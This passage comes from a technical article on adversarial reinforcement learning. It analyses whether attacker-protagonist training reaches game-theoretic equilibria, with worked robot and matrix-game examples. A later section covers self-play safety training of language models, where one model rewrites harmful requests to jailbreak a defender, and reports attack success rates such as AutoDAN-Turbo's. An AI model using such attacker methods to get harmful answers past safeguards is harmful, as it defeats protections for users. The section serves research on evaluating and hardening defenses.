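$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the players spiral outward. Smaller steps slow the spiral down but don't reverse it. The next table compares this with three other rules, starting at $x = 1$, $y = 0$:

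| Update rule, step size 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players move at once | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Both move at once, with a penalty on large $x$ and $y$ | 0.22 |

Taking turns most closely resembles adversarial training. The adversary reacts to the protagonist's new position, which stops the outward spiral, but the players circle the equilibrium forever on a closed curve because $x^2 + y^2 + \eta xy$ stays constant. In extragradient, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from its original position. This anticipates the opponent's reaction, so the players spiral inward.

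The last row is an example of regularization. It penalizes the protagonist by $0.1x^2$ and the adversary by $0.1y^2$, which pulls both toward zero. The equilibrium stays in the same place here, but regularization usually moves it. In the matrix from state 1 of the two-state game, the protagonist can guarantee 1 by picking each option half the time. Suppose each player gets a bonus for randomizing, so that at equilibrium it picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff to that player and the temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. At $\tau = 1$ the protagonist picks its first option with probability 0.58 and guarantees only 0.84. At $\tau = 0.1$ it guarantees 0.98. Researchers often call this solution a quantal response equilibrium.

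Another remedy in matrix games is to average the policies over the whole run. The average can approach the equilibrium while the current policies circle around it. But Daskalakis and colleagues point out that this argument depends on convexity. Markov games lack convexity, as the example of the robot at the plank showed, so an average of good policies is not automatically good.

### A slow protagonist and a fast adversary

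Daskalakis and colleagues proved the first finite-sample convergence result for policy gradient methods in which each player learns only from the state, its own actions and its own rewards, without seeing the opponent's actions. Unlike in ordinary training, one player learns much more slowly than the other. The fast player therefore stays close to a best response, and the slow player improves against a nearly worst-case opponent.

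The guarantee covers only the slow player. In the robot example, suppose the robot learns slowly and pushes left slightly more than half the time. The adversary quickly learns to push right, so the robot gradually pushes left less often. Once the robot pushes left less than half the time, the adversary switches to pushing left. The robot stays near the equilibrium while the adversary swings between extremes. If the adversary is the slow learner instead, it stays near the equilibrium and the robot swings between always pushing left and always pushing right. Each of those policies has a worst-case value of 0, so someone who wants a robust protagonist should let the adversary learn faster.

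The theorem bounds the slow player's exploitability, the amount by which its worst-case value falls short of the value of the game. After a number of episodes polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game, a policy chosen at random from the training run has an expected exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$, though the last policy could still be bad. The slow player's learning rate is proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's to $\varepsilon^6$, so for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the slow player's rate is about 30,000 times smaller, ignoring constants. Daskalakis and colleagues say that these exponents can almost certainly be improved.

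Several other conditions matter for trained robots:

- The game has finitely many states and actions, and at every step it has some chance of ending.
- Each policy is a table of probabilities, and both players keep exploring.
- Training starts often enough in every state that play can reach when one side best-responds.

The earlier game with the fork and the ledge fails the last condition if training always starts at the fork. A robot that walks on reaches the ledge whatever the adversary does, but the starting distribution gives the ledge zero probability, so the bound is infinite.

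The proof also shows that, against a fixed opponent, a player whose policy is a table of action probabilities can't get stuck in a bad local optimum if the starting states cover the game well enough. Any pair of policies where neither player can improve by following its own gradient is then close to an equilibrium, so the difficulty is reaching such a pair. A neural network ties together the action probabilities at different states, which can introduce bad local optima.

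### Guarantees for the final policies

Practitioners deploy the last policy, or one that did well in tests, so they would like a guarantee for the policies at the end of training (last-iterate convergence). In 2021, Daskalakis and colleagues knew of no such guarantee, even for a one-state game with exact gradients. The only general proof technique they knew of requires the gradients at every pair of policies to point, at least weakly, toward one fixed target. They showed that this condition fails in a one-state game, although extragradient converged on that game in their simulation.

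Progress since then has been substantial. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) reports that a method closely related to extragradient had already been shown to converge in this sense, although the bound on the number of steps was very large. The paper's goal is a faster method that uses the same update rule for both players and reaches either a Nash equilibrium or a quantal response equilibrium. Such results typically use exact information about rewards and transitions.

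Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves a guarantee for players that learn from a single continuous run without seeing each other's actions. With high probability, the amount the two players could gain by deviating shrinks at a rate of about $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ steps, at every step and from every starting state. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as many steps, compared with more than 500 times as many under the best earlier guarantee of this kind, whose rate was slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$.

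The method restores the stage games by having each player keep an estimate of every state's value, which defines a stage game at each state. The players train their policies on those games while the estimates stay fixed. The estimates change only after the players have a new sample from every state, and then only slightly. A regularization term keeps the policies stable, and its weight falls more slowly when the value estimates lag behind. Zhang bounds the players' possible gains in terms of how far the policies are from saddle points of the current stage games and the Bellman residual of the current values. Ordinary adversarial training controls neither quantity directly.

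The guarantee assumes that under every pair of stationary policies, play gets from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. A robot that can't get up after a fall violates this assumption. The guarantee's bound on the number of training steps is also far too loose to predict training times. For $\gamma = 0.99$, two actions per player and an expected travel time of at most 10 steps, the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{21}$ steps to bring the gap down to 1 on a scale of 0 to 100, even without its constants and logarithms.

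Some games don't need such travel in both directions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a firm allocates a limited stock while an adversary chooses which requests arrive. Stock only runs down, so play never returns to an earlier state. The firm sees each request before responding, so its decision doesn't depend on how likely that request was. The adversary can affect that decision only through the value of later periods. The method updates the adversary several times for each update of the firm, and regularizes both. Wang, Li and colleagues prove that the current pair of policies approaches the regularized equilibrium geometrically, down to an error that depends on how accurate the value estimates and updates are.

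This proof covers policies stored as tables. Wang and colleagues also built a neural-network version for problems with ten products or resources, but they measured its revenue and did not prove that it converges.

### When the state can grow without limit

Robots have continuous states, and the simplest continuous case is a linear system with quadratic costs. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied Pinto and colleagues' loop to such systems in 2020, using exact gradients so that sampling noise couldn't be to blame. One of their examples has a single number $x$ as its state:

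$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t.$$

The protagonist chooses $u$ and the adversary chooses $w$. The protagonist wants to minimize the sum of $x^2 + u^2 - 2.07\,w^2$ over all time, without discounting. The last term is a price the adversary pays for its disturbances. Both players use linear rules, $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, so every step multiplies the state by

$$2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.$$

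If this factor is between −1 and 1, the state shrinks to zero and the system is stable. Otherwise the state doesn't settle and usually grows without limit. The equilibrium is $K = -5.50$ and $L = 0.88$, which gives a factor of 0.36.

The first cause of failure is a bad starting policy. Without an adversary, any $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 keeps the system stable, including $K = -4.6$, but the adversary has no best response to $K = -4.6$. Larger disturbances raise the protagonist's cost by more than they raise the adversary's penalty, so the adversary can gain without limit. Training the adversary therefore makes the system unstable, even with tiny gradient steps. The worst-case cost is finite only for $K$ between about −6.66 and −4.95. Zhang and colleagues call policies with finite worst-case cost robustly stabilizing.

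Training can also fail from a good start if the update schedule is bad. With $K = -6.6$ and 100 updates per phase, the adversary converges to its best response, $L = -2.56$. The protagonist then trains against this frozen rule, under which the adversary's penalty is $2.07 \times 2.56^2 \approx 13.6$ per unit of $x^2$. The protagonist's cost per unit of $x^2$ is $1 + K^2 - 13.6$, which becomes negative once $K$ rises above −3.55. Beyond that point, the protagonist lowers its cost by keeping the state large, because the frozen adversary keeps incurring the penalty for disturbances that a learning adversary would stop making. As $K$ approaches −2.92, the multiplication factor approaches 1, so the system nears instability and the protagonist's cost falls without limit.

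The scheme that provably converges starts from a robustly stabilizing policy for the protagonist and uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains the adversary to its best response. The outer loop then updates the protagonist with a single small natural gradient step, which rescales the gradient according to the states visited during play. Zhang and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy stays robustly stabilizing after every update and converges to the equilibrium, with an error of order $1/N$ after $N$ outer steps. Like Daskalakis and colleagues, they get their guarantee by making the protagonist learn more slowly than the adversary.

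Simpler schedules often worked in their simulations too. Single alternating steps and simultaneous steps both converged from robustly stabilizing starts. But some schedules with several adversary steps per protagonist step failed even from such starts, and it remained unclear which starting policies simultaneous steps need to converge. Zhang and colleagues also show how to repair a bad start by first lowering the greatest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance. This moved $K = -4.6$ into the safe range, and single alternating steps then converged.

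*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* also studies convergence in the linear-quadratic case. It uses an equivalence between a game with an imaginary adversary and a single risk-averse agent. Its algorithm trains a policy together with a value estimate.

Real motors and simulated adversaries have limited strength, so returns in a walking task can't diverge to infinity in the same way. The second failure is still relevant to such tasks, because a long phase against a frozen adversary rewards the protagonist for exploiting that particular adversary's behavior.

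### What recent methods prove

There is still little theory for neural networks. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) studies learners that estimate values with general function classes instead of tables. It gives guarantees under assumptions about the payoffs and about which states the data cover, but lists convergence to an equilibrium as an open problem.

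*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) offers a convergence argument for a driving policy trained against an adversary that generates the movements of other traffic and is penalized for deviating from realistic ones. It argues that alternating regularized updates form a contraction and reach the equilibrium of the regularized game. The argument applies to an idealized version of the method, not to the networks in the paper's experiments.

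Regularization alone does not guarantee that alternation converges. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, suppose the players take turns switching to their exact regularized best responses at temperature $\tau$. Near the equilibrium, each full round multiplies their distance from it by $1/\tau^2$. The players converge if $\tau$ is above 1, but at $\tau = 0.5$ a small deviation quadruples every round until they swing between near-certain choices. A temperature low enough to leave the equilibrium almost unchanged can be too low for full best responses to converge, in which case the players have to take smaller steps.

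Most other recent work measures return. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) focuses on training efficiency. Earlier methods that alternated between training an agent and an adversary that corrupts its observations needed twice as many training steps and could learn only from data collected with the current policies. The paper writes its target as an equilibrium, but an equilibrium that holds from every state may not exist when observations are corrupted. Anyone trying to prove convergence in general would first have to determine whether the target exists.

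In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a protagonist that must keep adapting to a new adversary before its own policy has settled. Each player is normally guided by a single value network, called a critic. They use several critics per player instead and combine the estimates to favor exploration early and caution later. The paper's theoretical guarantees concern the rule for combining the critics, and its evidence about the two-player game is the average return over five random seeds.

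In September 2026 much the same team published RACER, which addresses two sources of instability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, observe that a strong adversary keeps knocking a walking robot into states where it has little left to learn. They therefore change the adversary's reward from $-r$ to

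$$-\bigl(r + R(s)\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ is a risk score that rises as the robot gets closer to falling. The adversary now loses reward when the robot is in danger, so it learns to hold back there. The second change concerns the two critics that each player uses. Training takes the lower of their two estimates as a precaution, so large disagreements between them make the estimates too pessimistic, and RACER penalizes such disagreements.

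The paper gives no convergence theorem. It measures return over five random seeds under changed physical conditions and against newly trained adversaries. It uses "convergence" to mean the stage where the return curves level off.

RACER's first change also makes the game non-zero-sum, because the two players' rewards add up to $-R(s)$. If training reached an equilibrium of this game, the protagonist's policy would be a best response to an adversary that holds back when the robot stumbles, and Shapley's theorem would not guarantee its performance against an adversary that doesn't hold back. The game also changes during training, because the weights in the risk score are trained along with the policies.

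Training can also settle into an undesirable state. In a wind farm study, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), the protagonist steers turbines while an adversary falsifies sensor readings. Self-play, one of the training methods, appeared to converge to a state in which the adversary dominated the protagonist. This might reflect the true value of a game with a very strong adversary, or the protagonist might have stopped improving. The two training partners' rewards alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

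## If training has settled, is the learned policy an equilibrium policy?

A policy that has settled in training is not necessarily an equilibrium policy. If both networks' return curves have been flat for a long time and their policies have stopped changing, training no longer improves either network against the other. Equilibrium has the stronger requirement that neither network could do better from any state by switching to another policy.

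### How much a small residual can hide

The most direct evidence would be the Bellman residual. Suppose that a value function $V$ misses the minimax Bellman equation by at most $\delta$ at every state, and that both players use a saddle point of the stage game $G_s[V]$ at each state. Badger and colleagues prove that, from any starting state, neither player can then gain more than

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta$$

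by deviating. The proof uses the contraction argument twice. The protagonist's best return against the frozen adversary is the fixed point of a contraction. Applying that contraction to $V$ once gives $\Phi V$, because the adversary's half of a saddle point limits each stage game to its value. The first application changes $V$ by at most $\delta$, the next by at most $\gamma\delta$, then $\gamma^2\delta$ and so on, so the best return is within $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $\Phi V$. The return of the pair itself is within the same distance of $\Phi V$, and the two errors add up. The same reasoning shows that the protagonist's exploitability is also within the bound.

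With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 198, so a residual of 0.01 allows a loss of 1.98. A single decision can lose that much. Suppose a robot chooses once between two machines. The first gives no reward and the second gives a reward of 0.02 at every step forever, so they are worth 0 and 2. The value network assigns both a value of 1. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is $0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$ for the first machine and $0.02 + 0.99 = 1.01$ for the second, so the residual is only 0.01 at each. Because the network values the machines equally, the robot may pick the first, which loses $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$. That is the entire return available in this task, though it would be a small loss in a task with rewards of up to 1 per step, where returns can reach 100.

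The bound assumes that the players use exact saddle points, but trained policy networks have errors of their own. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) bounds the effect of such errors in games with a fixed number of steps. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the most that either player could gain in any stage game at step $h$, where the stage games are built from the correct values. Each player's worst-case value falls short by at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_h$ over the remaining steps. Errors of 0.01 at each of 100 steps therefore lower it by at most 1. This is much milder than the factor of 198, but $\varepsilon_h$ is again the largest error over all states.

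### What the training loss measures

Adversarial training does not normally compute the minimax residual. RACER, the recent method that makes the adversary hold back when the robot is about to fall, trains each player's value networks to minimize a squared error averaged over stored transitions. The error is the difference between the network's estimate and a target equal to the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

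The target assumes that the player continues with its current policy. A low loss therefore suggests that the network predicts the returns of the current pair of policies well, not that the pair is an equilibrium. In the two-state game, the protagonist that earns 6.71 from state 0 against the weak adversary earns 7.79 from state 1. A value network that outputs these two numbers predicts the pair's returns exactly. But the stage games built from them have values 7.01 and 7.04, so the minimax residual is 0.30 in state 0 and 0.75 in state 1.

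The average residual can also be small when the residual in one state is large. Suppose the data cover 10,000 states equally, and the minimax residual is 1 in one state and 0 in the rest. The mean squared residual is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01. Putting 0.01 into the bound gives a maximum loss of 1.98, but the bound uses the largest residual, which is 1, so the correct figure is 198. If every state makes up at least a fraction $m$ of the data, the largest residual is at most the root-mean-square residual divided by $\sqrt{m}$. This conversion doesn't work when positions vary continuously, because there is no such fraction.

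Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, worked out what a small average error does guarantee. They study finite games in which each round of training makes an error in estimating values and another in choosing the protagonist's policy. Let $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ be upper limits on the average size of these errors under the distribution of the data. After many rounds, the protagonist's exploitability, averaged over the starting states of interest, is at most

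$$\frac{2\gamma\,C\,\varepsilon + C'\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ appears squared because every round adds error to the values, and choosing a policy from those values magnifies the accumulated error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient of $C\varepsilon$ is 19,800.

$C$ and $C'$ measure how well the data cover the states the players could reach. For each number of steps, the probability of being in a state at that time is divided by the state's share of the data, and the largest ratio over all states and all policies of the two players is kept. $C$ and $C'$ are weighted averages of these largest ratios. With 10,000 equally represented states, no ratio can exceed 10,000. If some pair of policies can reach a state that has no data, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. Requiring data on every reachable state is demanding, because it includes states reached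 only by policies that neither player used in training.

Later work has refined this analysis without removing the need for coverage. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) applies the analysis to policy gradient methods. Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies*, obtained better bounds for strategies that change over time, but the bounds still contain a coverage coefficient. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, say it is unclear whether the 2015 bounds apply when a least-squares fit estimates the values, and give their own bounds, which are zero when the approximation error is zero. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* also controls errors only on average over the data, and more data does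 not reduce the term in its bound for what the chosen functions cannot represent.

### States that play never reaches

As in the example of the robot on the ledge, a pair of policies can be an equilibrium from the initial state and still contain a mistake in a state that play never reaches. Garrido-Merchán describes subgame perfection and Bellman's principle of optimality as the same requirement, so the mistake shows up in the minimax residual, though it may not show up in the training loss.

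Suppose the protagonist can either stop for a payoff of 1 or enter a second state, where the players play matching pennies once and the protagonist gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The protagonist stops, but in the second state it would always pick heads and the adversary would always pick tails. Stopping is a best response, because entering could earn at most $\gamma$. In the second state, the protagonist's policy guarantees only 0, while tossing a coin would guarantee 0.5. The minimax residual is therefore 0 at the start and 0.5 in the second state, but its average over visited states is 0 because play never reaches the second state.

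Occasional visits to the second state may not reveal the mistake either. If an accident puts the protagonist there once in 100 episodes, the mistake lowers the average return by about 0.005 per episode, which is hard to see in a noisy return curve. If the protagonist does learn from these visits, it may switch to tails, which beats the current adversary but still guarantees only 0.

The choice of adversary also affects which states the data cover. Wu and colleagues plotted the states that a simulated walking robot visited during training. With an ordinary adversary, the states were widely scattered, and in many of them the robot was low, tilted and barely moving. With RACER's adversary, they clustered around stable walking. Wu and colleagues see this as an improvement, and returns did rise. But it also leaves less data about states close to a fall, which makes it harder to support a claim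 of equilibrium from every state.

### Policies that the networks cannot represent

Even with complete coverage, training cannot find a policy that the network is unable to represent. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, a deterministic protagonist can guarantee only −1, and a deterministic adversary can only cap the protagonist's payoff at 1. Because these values differ, no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, which a network can represent if it outputs action probabilities but not if it outputs a single action per state.

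A restricted set of policies can also have its own equilibrium that is not an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose the two-state game starts in state 0 and the adversary's network cannot distinguish the states, so it must use the same probabilities in both. The restricted game has a saddle point in which the adversary picks its first option with probability 2/3. The protagonist always picks its first option in state 0 and picks it with probability 0.87 in state 1.

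The protagonist's return is 6.49, and neither side can improve with any policy available to it. But an adversary that can tell the states apart would pick its second option in state 0 and its first in state 1, lowering the return to −4.04. The equilibrium policy of the full game guarantees the protagonist 4.74. Testing the protagonist against new adversaries that also cannot tell the states apart would not expose this weakness, because none of them could lower the return below 6.49.

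### Local and global equilibria

Gradient methods compare a network with slightly different versions of itself. If neither player can gain from a small change to its own policy, the pair of policies is a local equilibrium. In a global equilibrium, neither player can gain from a large change either. Daskalakis and colleagues rule out bad local optima for policies stored as tables, but not for neural networks in general. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that describes the objective of adversarial training as generally nonconvex and nonconcave, so each player may have several separate local optima.

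For example, suppose a push from the left reduces a walking robot's reward by 1, a push from the front or back doesn't reduce it, and a push from the right reduces it by 5. The adversary's network outputs the direction of the push and has settled on the left. Turning the push slightly toward the front or back would do less harm, so the gradient keeps the direction where it is. The robot already handles pushes from the left as well as it can and is never pushed from the right, so its gradient is also zero. Both training curves are flat, but the adversary could do five times as much damage by pushing from the right.

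### A safety theorem for language models

Researchers have recently used equilibrium arguments to support safety claims about language models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender answers it, and a separate judge model scores the result. Their theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to any prompt is safe.

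The proof is by contradiction. Unsafe answers score −1, safe answers score at least 0, and refusals count as safe. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium score is at most −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so it isn't playing a best response, as an equilibrium requires.

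The theorem does not require perfection, because the attacker can send any prompt, whereas the ledge in the robot's game is out of the attacker's reach. But it requires the defender to give one fixed answer to each prompt. Suppose there are two prompts. The best answer to prompt A is a refusal, which scores 0. A careful answer to prompt B scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1. The attacker always sends A. The defender refuses A and would answer B carefully or unsafely with equal probability. The attacker gains nothing by switching to B, because the average score for B is also 0. The defender's answers to B don't affect its score, because the attacker never sends B. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, even though half of the defender's answers to B would be unsafe.

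*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. It requires subgame perfection instead, so the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. It proves that such a defender never gives an unsafe answer if every prompt has a safe one. The proof does not involve the attacker. The theorem amounts to saying that a defender which always gives the highest-scoring answer will not give an unsafe answer when a safe one is available. The attacker supplies prompts for training, so the practical difficulty is covering the prompts, which play the role of states.

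Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also observe that the defender's problem can be solved separately for each prompt. They reject the zero-sum formulation because an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good way to decline. In their game, the attacker instead tries to get harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused. The game also penalizes both players for moving away from their original models. They show that the equilibrium is unique with this penalty and policies stored as tables, then train neural networks to approximate it.

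The penalty keeps the equilibrium from being perfectly safe. The best policy multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales, where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the original model answers a prompt unsafely half the time, unsafe answers score 2 less than safe ones, and $\beta = 0.5$, then the equilibrium defender answers unsafely 1.8% of the time.

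The uniqueness argument also assumes that the defender's policy can depend on the original request, but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same prompt, the best answer to that prompt depends on how often each request produces it, and therefore on the attacker's policy. A robot with corrupted sensors has the same problem, because it cannot choose its action separately for each true state.

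An equilibrium defender can also be useless. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that if the game contains only malicious requests, refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy. Liu and colleagues avoid this by including harmless requests and penalizing the defender for refusing them. They also reward the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request and both players for following a set format.

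These extra rewards are not part of the game in the theorem, so Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on which policies the players may use. The guarantee then covers only attackers within the limits. The limits also exclude both policies the proof relies on, although Liu and colleagues state that the theorem applies unchanged. The defender can't refuse everything, because it may not refuse harmless requests, and the attacker can't send the same harmful prompt every time, because it must remain able to produce harmless ones. The conclusion can still be proved if the defender can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the same argument then works for the harmful prompts alone.

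### Did training reach the equilibrium?

Liu and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee convergence to one. As a sign that training approaches the safe region, they report that the defender's rate of harmless answers levels off near 100%. This rate measures its performance against its own training partner. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks reached near-perfect harmlessness in training too, and got there quickly. The difference appeared on adversarial prompts from outside the training set, here for a model with 14 billion parameters:

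| Training | Harmful answers to held-out adversarial prompts |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.2% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4% |
| Self-play | 27.2% |
| Self-play with added training on ordinary conversations | 37.2% |

Self-play helped a great deal, but the trained models did not reach the theorem's equilibrium. A defender at that equilibrium would have scored 0% on these tests, because they used the model's single most likely answer. Liu and colleagues say an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice. In another test, multi-turn attacks succeeded on 66% of the harmful requests tried, down from 76% for the original model. The theorem covers only single prompts, so this result can't be used to judge whether training reached the equilibrium, but it does show that the game leaves out attacks that often succeed.

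Using a single network for both roles also restricts the set of policies, because changing the attacker's parameters changes the defender too. Training therefore never tests whether one side could gain by deviating alone. Wen et al. and Paulus et al. both use separate networks.

Wen and colleagues say an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models and approximate it by training the two sides in turns. They then match attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 prompts, and conclude from the stabilizing results that the game reaches an equilibrium. But all of these players come from the same run. The theorem's equilibrium requires a safe answer to every prompt, and on adversarial prompts from another source, the judge model used in training still scored 19.8% of the 7-billion-parameter defender's answers as harmful, compared with 70.1% for the original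 model. The automated attack method AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 54.7% of the time against the defender, compared with 75% against the original model.

*CHASE* (2026) infers convergence from diminishing returns. Over three rounds of training, the average harmfulness score under five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then to 0.115, which the paper calls the characteristic signature of a converging game. Diminishing returns fit a local equilibrium equally well. If the improvements kept shrinking at the same rate, the score would level off near 0.08, not at 0. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that large-scale self-play was stable and made defenders more robust to held-out attacks than training against frozen attackers did. This is good evidence that the method works, but neither stability nor improvement shows how far the policies are from an equilibrium.

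This kind of training is known to cover the range of possible attacks poorly. Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that the reinforcement learning algorithm they used tends to make attacks less diverse as training proceeds. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics and found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. Self-play made the attacks more varied, but only as varied as if the attacker had used 4.6 tactics equally often.

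*DACE* (Yu, Wen et al., 2026), whose team overlaps with MAGIC's, concludes that standard joint training ends in a "shallow equilibrium" that makes the defender look safer than it is. The attacker narrows to a few successful strategies, and the defender becomes vulnerable again to attacks it had learned to resist. The training curve cannot show this renewed vulnerability once the attacker has stopped using those attacks, so *DACE* measures it by replaying old successful attacks against the current defender and checking whether they succeed more often than before.

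DACE addresses both problems by changing the training data. It classifies attacks by 12 categories of harm and 10 styles, and rewards the attacker for using combinations that have been rare. It also keeps a pool of successful attacks and continues to train the defender on those most likely to work. Yu and colleagues report a wider range of attacks and better robustness to attacks outside the training distribution. However, each of the 120 combinations contains an unlimited number of prompts, so an attacker can use every combination and still miss the prompts on which the defender fails.

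## What happens when trained policies meet new opponents or changed conditions?

New opponents often beat trained policies badly. When researchers have frozen a policy and trained a new opponent against it, the opponent has often won using a small fraction of the compute used to train the policy. Trained policies have done better under changed physical conditions. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, robots trained against an adversary handled new masses and friction better than robots trained without one, although the equilibrium guarantee explains only part of that success.

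### Returns belong to pairs of policies

In Garrido-Merchán's two-state game, the value from state 0 is 4.74. One pair of policies gave the protagonist a return of 6.71 from that state, only 1.97 above the value, even though both policies were poor. Against a worst-case adversary, the protagonist's policy would earn −1.26, which is 6.00 below the value. A best response to the adversary's policy would earn 13.29, which is 8.55 above the value. The return was close to the value because the two policies' errors partly cancelled.

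Even a return exactly equal to the game's value is not good evidence that the policies are in equilibrium. One protagonist in this game earned 4.74 against the equilibrium adversary but −10 against another. A steady return is not good evidence either. In another of Garrido-Merchán's computed examples, two learners' average return stayed at zero for two thousand steps while their divergence from the equilibrium grew from 0.036 to 1.202.

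### Measuring one policy on its own

Write $V^{\pi,\sigma}$ for the return when the protagonist uses policy $\pi$ and the adversary uses $\sigma$. In this notation, the exploitability of $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = V^* - \min_{\sigma} V^{\pi,\sigma}$$

It is 6.00 for the protagonist above and zero for an equilibrium policy. If the game is too large to compute the minimum exactly, a tester can train an opponent $\hat\sigma$ instead. It can't do more harm than the most harmful opponent, so

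$$V^* - V^{\pi,\hat\sigma} \;\le\; \mathrm{expl}(\pi).$$

A trained opponent therefore gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is. A successful attack shows that the policy has a weakness, but an attack may fail just because the opponent learned badly.

The bound also requires knowing $V^*$. That is easy in a symmetric game, where an equilibrium player wins at least as often as it loses. Nobody knows the value of a typical game between a robot and its disturbances, so a low return might come from a poor policy or from an adversary that no policy could resist. One solution is to measure the pair. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the average of the two players' shortfalls:

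$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi',\sigma} - \min_{\sigma'} V^{\pi,\sigma'}}{2}$$

The value of the game cancels out. For the pair above, the result is $(13.29 + 1.26)/2 = 7.28$. This measure is zero only for an equilibrium, but we can't tell from a positive number alone which player's policy is exploitable.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute this number exactly for five medium-sized games: a version of Liar's Dice, and four variants of tic-tac-toe or the board game Hex in which players don't see all of each other's moves. The games have millions of information states (situations a player can tell apart), but each computation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

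Rudolph and colleagues then compared seven learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Many researchers had believed that ordinary policy gradient methods fail in such games, because best responses cycle, and had built more elaborate algorithms from game-theoretic procedures that are proven to converge. None of the four elaborate algorithms outperformed the three ordinary ones. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies had tuned the ordinary methods poorly, in particular by giving them too small a bonus for randomizing.

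This is encouraging for adversarial training, which also relies on policy gradients. But the games are short and have finitely many positions, so the result doesn't show how exploitable a trained robot is.

For larger games, researchers use trained opponents instead. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained one with search and reinforcement learning and found that its results converged to the exact exploitability in small games. *NashPG* (2025) computes exploitability exactly where possible, and in larger games it trains a new exploiter from scratch at every checkpoint. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test for policies that play two-player Atari games. Agreement in small games is reassuring, but the exploiter could still miss weaknesses in a large one.

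NashPG also plays its final policies against those of other methods, in matches of 1,024 games. These matches take little compute, but they don't measure how exploitable a policy is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always picks rock beats one that always picks scissors, while the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against both. A tournament made up mostly of players that always pick scissors would therefore rank the always-rock player first, even though its policy is maximally exploitable.

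### Wrestlers and runners

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a policy practices against copies or earlier versions of the players in its own training run. The robots had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each new opponent for 20 million steps against a robot whose policy was frozen. The opponent could observe the robot's behavior but not the inside of its network.

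In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The original blocker stopped the runner in 47% of episodes, and the new one stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The new blocker lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

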